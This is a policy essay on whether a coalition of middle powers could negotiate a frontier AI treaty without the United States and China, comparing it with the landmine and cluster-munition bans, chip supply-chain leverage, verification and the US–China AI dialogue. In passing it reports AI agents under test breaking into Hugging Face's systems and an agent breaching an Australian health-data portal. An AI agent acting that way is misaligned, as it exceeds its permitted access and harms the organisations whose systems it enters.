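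The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes the signatories' request as one to prepare mechanisms for later use. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their reason, which is that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of American policy at the time. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules, and Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

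Canada and Norway began their treaty processes after they stopped waiting for the United States to agree, whereas the employees want the United States to go first. This makes sense for people whose companies are mostly American.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In 2006, as foreign minister, Støre announced the first Oslo conference on cluster munitions. Finland had left the Mine Ban Treaty eight months before the launch of the AI statement.

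The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) counts 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Union, who endorsed the call at first. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, reports that the number had passed 30 by the end of October. The original 20 countries include Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa, all members of the Ottawa core group of 11. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list.

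The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which the leaders do not specify.

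"Explore" commits a government to even less than "elaborate", the verb Russia accepted at the CCW two months later. Turkey endorsed the call although it opposes a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, which suggests that governments gave up little by endorsing it.

The organizers seem to have chosen mild language on purpose. *AI*, a report on the Greek site enikos.gr about an interview with Politico, says the leaders did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb said he personally preferred an agency within the UN framework like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. But he wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved. He hoped more countries would join and argued that guardrails would serve American and Chinese interests too. Norway had been much less accommodating over the Oslo Declaration,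 but this time it helped write a text that almost any government could sign.

### Draft treaties

Researchers and campaigners have written much stricter texts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computing power. The parties would also negotiate an enforcement agency, prepare for emergencies and protect whistleblowers. Andrea Miotti now runs the campaign group ControlAI and still argues for a ban, most recently in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti 2026).

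The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft agreement titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, stop dangerous research and verify that members complied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty".

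These texts differ most from the Mine Ban Treaty in how they treat non-parties. A country that stays out of the mine treaty may keep its mines, and members can only criticize it. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-parties would lose access to them. The draft also provides for "Protective Actions" and a dispute process meant to minimize unnecessary ones.

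The drafts show that a frontier AI treaty can contain real prohibitions, such as a limit on training. But Austria managed the landmine draft through a series of conferences, while no government appears to have put any of the AI drafts forward for negotiation.

### Coalitions of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* contains the most detailed plan for starting an agreement without the superpowers. Member countries would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on which research was too dangerous and on a penalty for each violation. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence, arguing that the dangerous research amounts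 to an imminent armed attack. The paper acknowledges that these measures depart significantly from established custom.

The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Enough rich countries could meet the economic threshold, but the population threshold is about 1.6 billion people. The 20 countries that first endorsed the Norwegian and Finnish call, together with the rest of the European Union, have fewer than half that many. Without India or China, the coalition would need many members in Africa, Asia and Latin America before its penalties applied.

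LaForge and Orr make the more conventional proposal that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members allow AI companies into their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. They suggest setting red lines at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Canada comes up often as a possible leader. The Canadian technology site BetaKit reports in *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* that some AI policy experts at a discussion at the British High Commission in Ottawa thought Canada could lead. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries, but he wants them to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources to develop advanced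 AI, so they don't have to depend on American or Chinese systems.

The phrase "middle-power coalition" covers two quite different aims, building AI together and limiting it. A strict limit on training could later stand in the way of a government that joined to get its own frontier model. The states in the Oslo Process did not face this conflict because they had no plans to develop cluster munitions together.

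### Who invokes Ottawa for frontier AI?

The organizers of the red lines campaign are explicitly trying something similar. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty and the nuclear weapons ban as evidence that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can produce binding treaties when the largest military powers refuse to join. They wrote that by the end of 2026, governments could either start a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or have an "alliance of willing states" launch treaty talks through a joint ministerial statement. The leaders' call in September did not start a resolution or launch treaty talks.

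The organizers make this argument only briefly, and they also make one that supports the opposite approach. They describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which rival governments can agree, and they cite treaties that the superpowers joined, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A campaign that wants every major power to sign has to choose prohibitions they will all accept, while an alliance of willing states can choose stricter ones and proceed without the others. The campaign has not chosen between these approaches, which may help it attract signatures but would be a problem once someone had to draft a treaty.

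Most other writers who apply the two processes to AI are writing about weapons. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), a paper on the Thai foreign ministry's website, attributes Ottawa's success to the partnership between middle powers and campaigners who had field data. The paper discusses AI governance broadly, but its analysis is of autonomous weapons. Uppsala University (2026) likewise recommends the Oslo method for military AI.

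Writers on frontier AI tend to prefer nuclear precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. The count alone is weak evidence of a preference because she searched for such works, but she also finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risks. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls, but not the mine or cluster munition treaties. In a talk on the MIRI proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker names the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

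The reason is probably verification, which Wasil and colleagues call essential. Parties to the mine treaty mostly report on their own compliance, and the treaty has survived Ukraine's violations. But people who think a single superintelligent system could kill everyone cannot accept an AI treaty with even one violator.

Few people have set out the Ottawa comparison for frontier AI in enough detail to attract a direct rebuttal, but the argument in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* would serve as one. It cites UN talks about cyberspace, which took a decade to produce 11 voluntary norms, and concludes that consensus norms are possible only if the main adversaries take part. That is a fair reading of the cyber talks, but Canada and Norway were not seeking consensus. The article's stronger point is that China's freely downloadable models are already used across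 Asia, Africa and Latin America, and rules that bind only Western developers would not cover them. Just Security, an American law and policy site, supports a treaty but says that middle powers have little control over the most extreme risks anyway.

### No single forum to leave

Governments discuss frontier AI in many forums, but none of these has a mandate to negotiate limits.

| Forum | Status in late 2026 | What it can decide |
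|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Past meetings at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and Delhi; Geneva planned for June 2027 | Voluntary declarations and company pledges |
| UN scientific panel | First thematic brief released in September 2026 | Scientific findings, but no rules |
| UN Global Dialogue | Meeting scheduled in Geneva for July 2026 | Recommendations and a record of the discussion |
| G7 and G20 | France chairs the G7 until the end of 2026; Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 | Joint statements |
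| UN General Assembly | Call for Control launched alongside its September session | Resolutions by vote, including one to open treaty talks |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Binding duties for states that join |

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the United States and China joined the same declaration. At the Seoul summit the following year, leading companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, but a summit cannot oblige anyone to keep such a promise. The organizers of the red lines campaign hoped governments would endorse some initial prohibitions at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Their later account of the campaign's progress mentions a workshop in Delhi but no such endorsement.

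The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a different job, establishing what is known. Its first thematic brief covered AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). In the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The Tribune reports that the panel treated the incident as a sign that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Such findings could help a treaty campaign, but the panel cannot start negotiations.

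The UN Security Council comes closest to being a blocked forum. It can bind every member state, but the United States and China both have a veto. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the Council about the dangers of AI in September 2026. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any centralized international control.

Because frontier AI has no blocked forum, a government that wanted to open talks would not have to defend itself against the charge of undermining existing ones, as Norway had to in 2006. The General Assembly could also open talks by vote. But the failed CCW conferences gave Canada and Norway an obvious moment to act and a list of frustrated governments to invite. Frontier AI has no such moment, because governments can always wait for another summit. Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the CCW's poor record partly on its lack of a common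 purpose and of deadlines, and most of the AI forums lack both too.

### Is the Council of Europe's convention already a willing-states treaty?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, has produced a binding treaty on AI that countries outside Europe can join. Canada signed it in February 2025, and *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2025) describes it as a common legal framework for risks to human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

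In one sense this is a treaty among willing states, since China and Russia had no part in writing it and cannot block it. But it was not a way around American opposition, since the United States helped negotiate the text and signed it on the first day, under President Biden.

The convention also does not ban any AI system or limit its training. It requires parties to make sure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

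The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries advocates of frontier limits. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's duties directly or take other suitable measures. The convention also generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which would include training a new frontier model. This exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue about whether the exception covers the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

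A later protocol could in principle add stricter rules for frontier systems, but the parties would have to want one, and many of them joined a treaty that required much less.

### The parts that exist and the parts that are missing

| Part of the Ottawa and Oslo model | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Core group that drafts and recruits | Norway and Finland recruit supporters, but no group of states is drafting a treaty |
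| Entry declaration | More than 30 leaders endorse a call, with no promise to conclude a treaty |
| Agreed prohibition | None; proposals range from a training limit to a ban on superintelligence |
| Deadline | The end of 2026, set by campaigners and not by governments |
| Voting rule | None, because there are no negotiations |
| Humanitarian organizations with field evidence | Campaigners and scientists, with evidence mainly from tests and security incidents |
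| Host for negotiations | No offer to host treaty talks |

The core group would be the easiest gap to fill, since Norway has done this work before and many of its old partners have endorsed the call. Agreeing on a prohibition looks harder. Everyone at the first Ottawa conference knew the aim was to ban anti-personnel mines, but supporters of limits on frontier AI disagree about whether to ban any of it or only test it.

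Campaigns to limit frontier AI may never have the humanitarian part of the model. The humanitarian case on AI still mostly concerns weapons, as in ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). Campaigners against mines could collect field evidence without an arms company's permission, whereas evidence about frontier models comes largely from the companies that build them or from evaluators those companies let in. Campaigners also have no survivors of superintelligence to bring to a conference, and if its critics are right, there might never be any. The Hugging Face break-in did have a victim, but it was a company.

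The leaders asked for independent evaluators with proper access, who could produce some of the missing evidence. Investigators might then check a company's safety claims, as the M85 study checked the failure rate claimed by the manufacturer.

Britain has come closest to volunteering as host. It did not join the September call, but according to Chatham House, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his General Assembly speech to commit British leadership to a global agreement on AI. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 gives him a platform, but the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. Støre told Politico that he would be encouraged to see the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency take up the issue.

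## Would a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China help?

A treaty without the United States and China could reduce some of the harm that AI does inside its member states. It would do much less about what most worries advocates of frontier limits, a system that nobody can control, because nearly all the developers likely to build one are based in those two countries. Members might be able to put pressure on those developers through the chip industry or their own markets. But most members depend on the United States for technology and defence, so applying that pressure would be risky.

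### How restraint adds up

Suppose ten states each cause ten units of harm with landmines, 100 in total. If seven join a ban and obey it, harm falls to 30. The other three can go on laying mines, but any that joins later will reduce the harm further. In reality, the states that join may be the ones that lay few mines. If the seven had caused only 14 of the 100 units, the ban would leave 86, which is disappointing but still an improvement.

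Suppose that ten states share one danger, an AI system that escapes human control, and that the size of the danger depends on the least restrained of the leading developers. If seven of the states join a treaty and that developer works in a state outside it, the seven could give up AI research completely without reducing the danger.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global public goods, which benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them, by how countries' contributions combine. Some goods depend on the single best effort, some on the states that contribute least, and some on the combined efforts of all. A reviewer of the book, in an article also titled *Why Cooperate?*, notes that one rich country could build a missile system to divert an asteroid for everybody, and that the world can limit climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, which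 emit very little.

Barrett discusses mutual restraint in a separate chapter. In these agreements, states settle what they should not do. Mine bans and limits on frontier AI are both of this kind, but they can differ in how each state's restraint affects the total harm.

| How efforts combine | Familiar case | AI case | What seven of ten states could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state's restraint counts | Landmines | Social scoring, AI-generated abuse images, unsafe products | Less harm, mainly at home |
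| The least restrained state decides | Smallpox, which could spread again from one country | Loss of control; a downloadable model that helps people make biological weapons | Possibly nothing |
| The best effort serves everyone | Asteroid defence | Safety tests, repairs to vulnerable software | A great deal, even without a treaty |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, counts biological weapons made with AI and cyberattacks by AI agents among the dangers that most worry him, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). A treaty among willing states would do little about either danger if the models came from countries that hadn't joined. Australia, whose prime minister endorsed the call for international oversight of AI that Stubb launched with Norway, has already had this problem. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that an OpenAI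 agent breached an Australian government portal for health data. An Australian ban on dangerous training would not have applied to an American company's agent, though better-protected government networks might have kept it out.

In practice, several developers could each cause a disaster, so the overall risk may not depend only on the least careful one. Suppose four leading developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 18.5 per cent. If two of the developers stopped, it would fall to just under 10 per cent. Partial restraint would then work almost as well as it does for mines, but a treaty among states with no leading developer would leave the risk at 18.5 per cent.

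Such a treaty could still prevent the risk from growing. If its members would otherwise have pooled their money to create a fifth developer, as risky as each of the existing four, the total risk would have risen to about 22.6 per cent. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states made a similar promise not to acquire a weapon they did not yet have. But governments that want their own frontier models would find it hard to promise not to build them while American companies kept building theirs.

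### Levers that mine-ban states lacked

In 1997 Canada could not stop Russia from making landmines, which are cheap and simple. Frontier AI, however, requires chips that very few companies can make, several of them in middle powers.

| Lever | Where it lies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands (ASML), Germany (Zeiss), Japan (Tokyo Electron) | Machines already sold keep working, and ASML relies on American parts |
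| Chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung) | Both places rely on American military support |
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Micron, an American company, also makes it |
| Data centres | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore and others | They need American chips |
| Market access | EU, India, Japan, Brazil and others | A company can train a model without selling it there |

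ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China since 2019. This shows that a small country can hold back a large one's chip industry, but the Netherlands did so with American support. It has never tried anything similar against the United States, which could respond by disrupting ASML's production, because the company builds the machines' light sources in California.

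An embargo would also work slowly. Chips already in data centres would keep running, and refusing to sell new chipmaking machines might take years to reduce the supply of chips. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster. Either measure would hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, because China has never had ASML's best machines and is trying to build its own supply chain. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, estimates that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A coalition that slowed only American companies could help China catch up without making frontier AI any safer.

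Taiwan could in theory apply the most pressure, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, though it has also started making advanced chips in Arizona. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and it might not be able to join a treaty negotiated at the UN because it is not a member. South Korea hosts American troops and faces a nuclear-armed neighbour. Neither government has an obvious reason to risk American protection for a training limit.

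The levers are also useful to these governments for keeping access to the best models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends that middle powers look for leverage in the supply chain so that the United States will hesitate to cut them off. In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access. The government later lifted the restriction, but the episode gave those countries a good reason to use their leverage to secure access. A government that also demanded slower development would be using the same threat to seek two concessions.

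The United States also influences which countries can host large data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. If Malaysia prohibited frontier training, an American company could train elsewhere, while a Malaysian company would need American permission to get the chips. The United Arab Emirates, which endorsed the call for control of frontier AI, also depends on American export approval for the huge data-centre campus that OpenAI, Nvidia and others announced there in May 2025.

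### Could access to markets do more?

Market access is the most promising source of leverage because a government can use it without breaking up a supply chain. If India, Japan and the EU all demanded the tests and audits that LaForge and Orr propose, companies that refused would lose many customers.

The threat becomes credible only once enough governments join. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, ask whether linking trade to something like climate protection can make countries better off. Simple theory suggests that the link is at best a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Governments seeking audits of AI models face a similar problem, though the paper is not about AI. A medium-sized country that demands an audit alone may lose access to the model, whereas a large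 group may get the audit. Each government would therefore prefer to join a group that already exists.

A sales rule also has a large gap, because it covers only the products a company sells, and the most dangerous system might be one it keeps for its own research. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. To close the gap, a coalition could make market access conditional on how a company handles all its models, including unreleased ones. The companies and the US government would resist this far more strongly than a product test.

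Middle powers have sometimes resisted US pressure together. The Hindustan Times article *How to survive a predatory world order* describes how European governments backed Denmark when President Trump threatened to take Greenland. Financial markets reacted badly, the Europeans said they were ready to retaliate over trade, and Trump settled for a security pact. But the article calls the broader response to Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's appeal for middle-power cooperation "distinctly patchy". Brazil, South Africa and India are unsure why Canada should lead them.

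Technology is one of the areas where middle powers are most dependent on others. The Búsqueda column *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias* notes that Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply a large share of Europe's digital services, and that limits on Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network showed how dangerous such dependence can be. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful that middle powers can keep some technological independence by acting together, though none can match the United States or China alone.

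A large coalition could probably get companies to test the products they sell to its members. Stopping an American training run would require members to use their chip-industry leverage against their main ally. They might do that after a disaster, but little they have done in 2026 suggests they would now.

### Staff, investors and customers

Stigma might influence AI companies even if it did not influence their governments. Frontier developers depend on a fairly small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs, whereas a mine factory could replace most of its workers. More than a thousand employees of leading companies have signed a letter asking for help in slowing AI development, so some of them might listen to a treaty's supporters.

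Google's history suggests that employees can change a company's policy without a treaty, but that the change may not last. In 2018 several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract end and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and employees had no binding rule to cite against the decision.

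Investors are a weaker source of pressure, even though frontier companies need a lot of outside capital. Norway's government pension fund excludes companies that make cluster munitions, but those companies are a tiny part of the stock market, while the largest technology companies are a substantial part. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the fund's rules, partly because ministers feared that the fund might have to sell shares in some of those technology companies. If Norway is reluctant to exclude them, other investors are unlikely to do so over a treaty that the United States has rejected.

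Customers would need to know what to object to. People could see what a mine did to a child, but an AI company may sell a useful coding assistant and train a dangerous model in the same data centre. Stigma would be more likely to work against a specific act, such as releasing a system that had failed an independent safety test. Customers would also need an acceptable alternative. A boycott would achieve little if banks in the coalition's countries replaced an American model with an untested Chinese one.

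### Why self-reporting may not be enough

The mine ban can rely on self-reporting and independent researchers because mines do their damage gradually. If a government secretly lays a thousand mines, surveyors or hospitals will probably notice, and other governments can object before it lays many more. One secret training run could matter much more if it produced a system its developer could not control, and learning about the run a year later might not help.

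Self-reporting failed under the biological weapons treaty, which has no formal inspections. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that became public only because defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it worried about companies' proprietary information. AI developers would raise the same objection, since an inspector who could check a training run might also learn how to copy it.

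Other treaties are much more intrusive. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), each country stationed inspectors at some of the other's facilities day and night. They checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Inspectors outside a chip factory could in principle count what leaves in a similar way. But such inspections last only while both governments allow them. Russia stopped inspections under the successor treaty, New START, in August 2022.

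Inspectors also miss violations. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran that IAEA inspectors had missed. The agency then investigated and found violations. A frontier AI treaty would therefore need both technical monitoring and protection for employees who report their own companies.

Computing hardware is the easiest part of frontier AI to monitor. Large training runs need tens of thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so satellite images, building permits and grid connections can reveal where they might take place. Manufacturers' sales records indicate roughly how many chips exist. Outsiders can already use these methods to find most very large data centres without the owner's cooperation.

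Inspectors cannot tell from a satellite image whether the chips inside a data center are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, they would need access to the site, the operator's records or special features in the chips. Researchers have proposed chips that could report their location or prove how much computing a job used, but a rival government would want to test such features carefully before relying on them. Better training methods might also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips and stay below the treaty's limit.

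The United States runs the main working system of control over AI hardware by deciding who may buy advanced American chips. AsiaOne reports that the November US restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A coalition without the United States and China could inspect its own members' data centres and ask their companies for sales records, but it could not inspect the American and Chinese sites where most frontier training happens.

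According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister, like Stubb, has compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. The IAEA cannot punish violators itself, but it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. If an AI agency worked the same way, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The agency's findings would still be useful to governments and the public as warnings, even without penalties.

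### An agreement between the leading powers first

The main alternative is for the United States and China to agree on limits first and for other states to join later. Their agreement would cover most of the important developers, and each side would have the intelligence services and economic power to check on the other. Several of the most important arms control treaties began with the states that had the weapons.

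The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. A study by Boudreaux and others, summarized by Hatz, concludes that it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. In this account, the NPT became possible in the 1960s only after each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an advantage in stopping more states from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a multilateral AI agreement will have a similar basis until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

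This may be too pessimistic about AI. A system that escaped control could harm the country that built it, so two rivals might want a limit even if one was clearly ahead. But both would have to believe in the danger, and the country ahead would have to believe the other was complying.

Chemical weapons are the more encouraging case. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making them and destroy most of their stocks. States then completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, under the consensus rule that landmine campaigners later decided to avoid. The convention now has 193 members and its own inspectors, who can visit chemical plants. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but the convention still shows that a broad treaty with serious inspections is possible once the countries that hold most of the weapons want one.

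### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither statement mentions a limit on training.

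Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one told the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

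Before the next summit, Bessent gave the dialogue somewhat broader aims. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he wanted the two countries to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Sharing test methods could be useful and would not require either country to give up its lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This came in the same week as the autonomous weapons conference in Geneva. It may prove important, but Bessent did not define a major military action, and a small autonomous drone might not count as one. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military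 Situations* (2026), gave a broader and vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

The agreement does not restrict how companies develop frontier models. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that hours before the meeting, Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. The two leaders expect to meet again at a G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to deal with a dispute over chips and an expiring trade truce.

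Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US and China can agree on. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so neither government wants to slow down first. Still, a modest rule that both governments followed could reduce the risk of losing control of AI more than a strict rule among states with no frontier developers.

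### Would a coalition help or get in the way?

The history of the NPT suggests that smaller states can prepare the way for a great-power agreement without excluding the great powers. Ireland began pressing for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. The superpowers did most of the later bargaining, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

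A coalition on frontier AI could do similar work by developing safety tests, training inspectors and trying out monitoring in its members' own data centres. The United States and China would then have working methods to adopt if they decided to agree. PYMNTS mentions proposals for middle powers to share testing facilities and incident monitoring. None of this requires the leading powers' permission, and better tests would be useful even if no treaty followed.

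Other countries also have interests that a deal between Washington and Beijing might ignore. The two governments could agree to warn each other about an escaped agent without agreeing to warn Australia. They could also restrict access to powerful models in a way that protected their own companies. Many states already object that the NPT divided the world into nuclear and non-nuclear countries, and an AI equivalent might draw the same objection. Other countries would have a better chance of changing the terms if they formed a coalition with its own draft and experts.

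A treaty without the United States and China could be counterproductive if the American government saw it as an attempt to restrain only American companies. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, an embargo on chip equipment would help China, and the government might respond by cutting the treaty's members off from American technology. China could also praise the treaty's rules in public while its developers continued to work outside them.

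The Finnish and Norwegian organizers have so far avoided this problem by asking for oversight and allowing both powers to join. Their call therefore does not stop anyone from training any model. If they later want a binding treaty, they could begin with tests and audits that apply equally to American and Chinese models sold in member states, and leave out the chip embargo.
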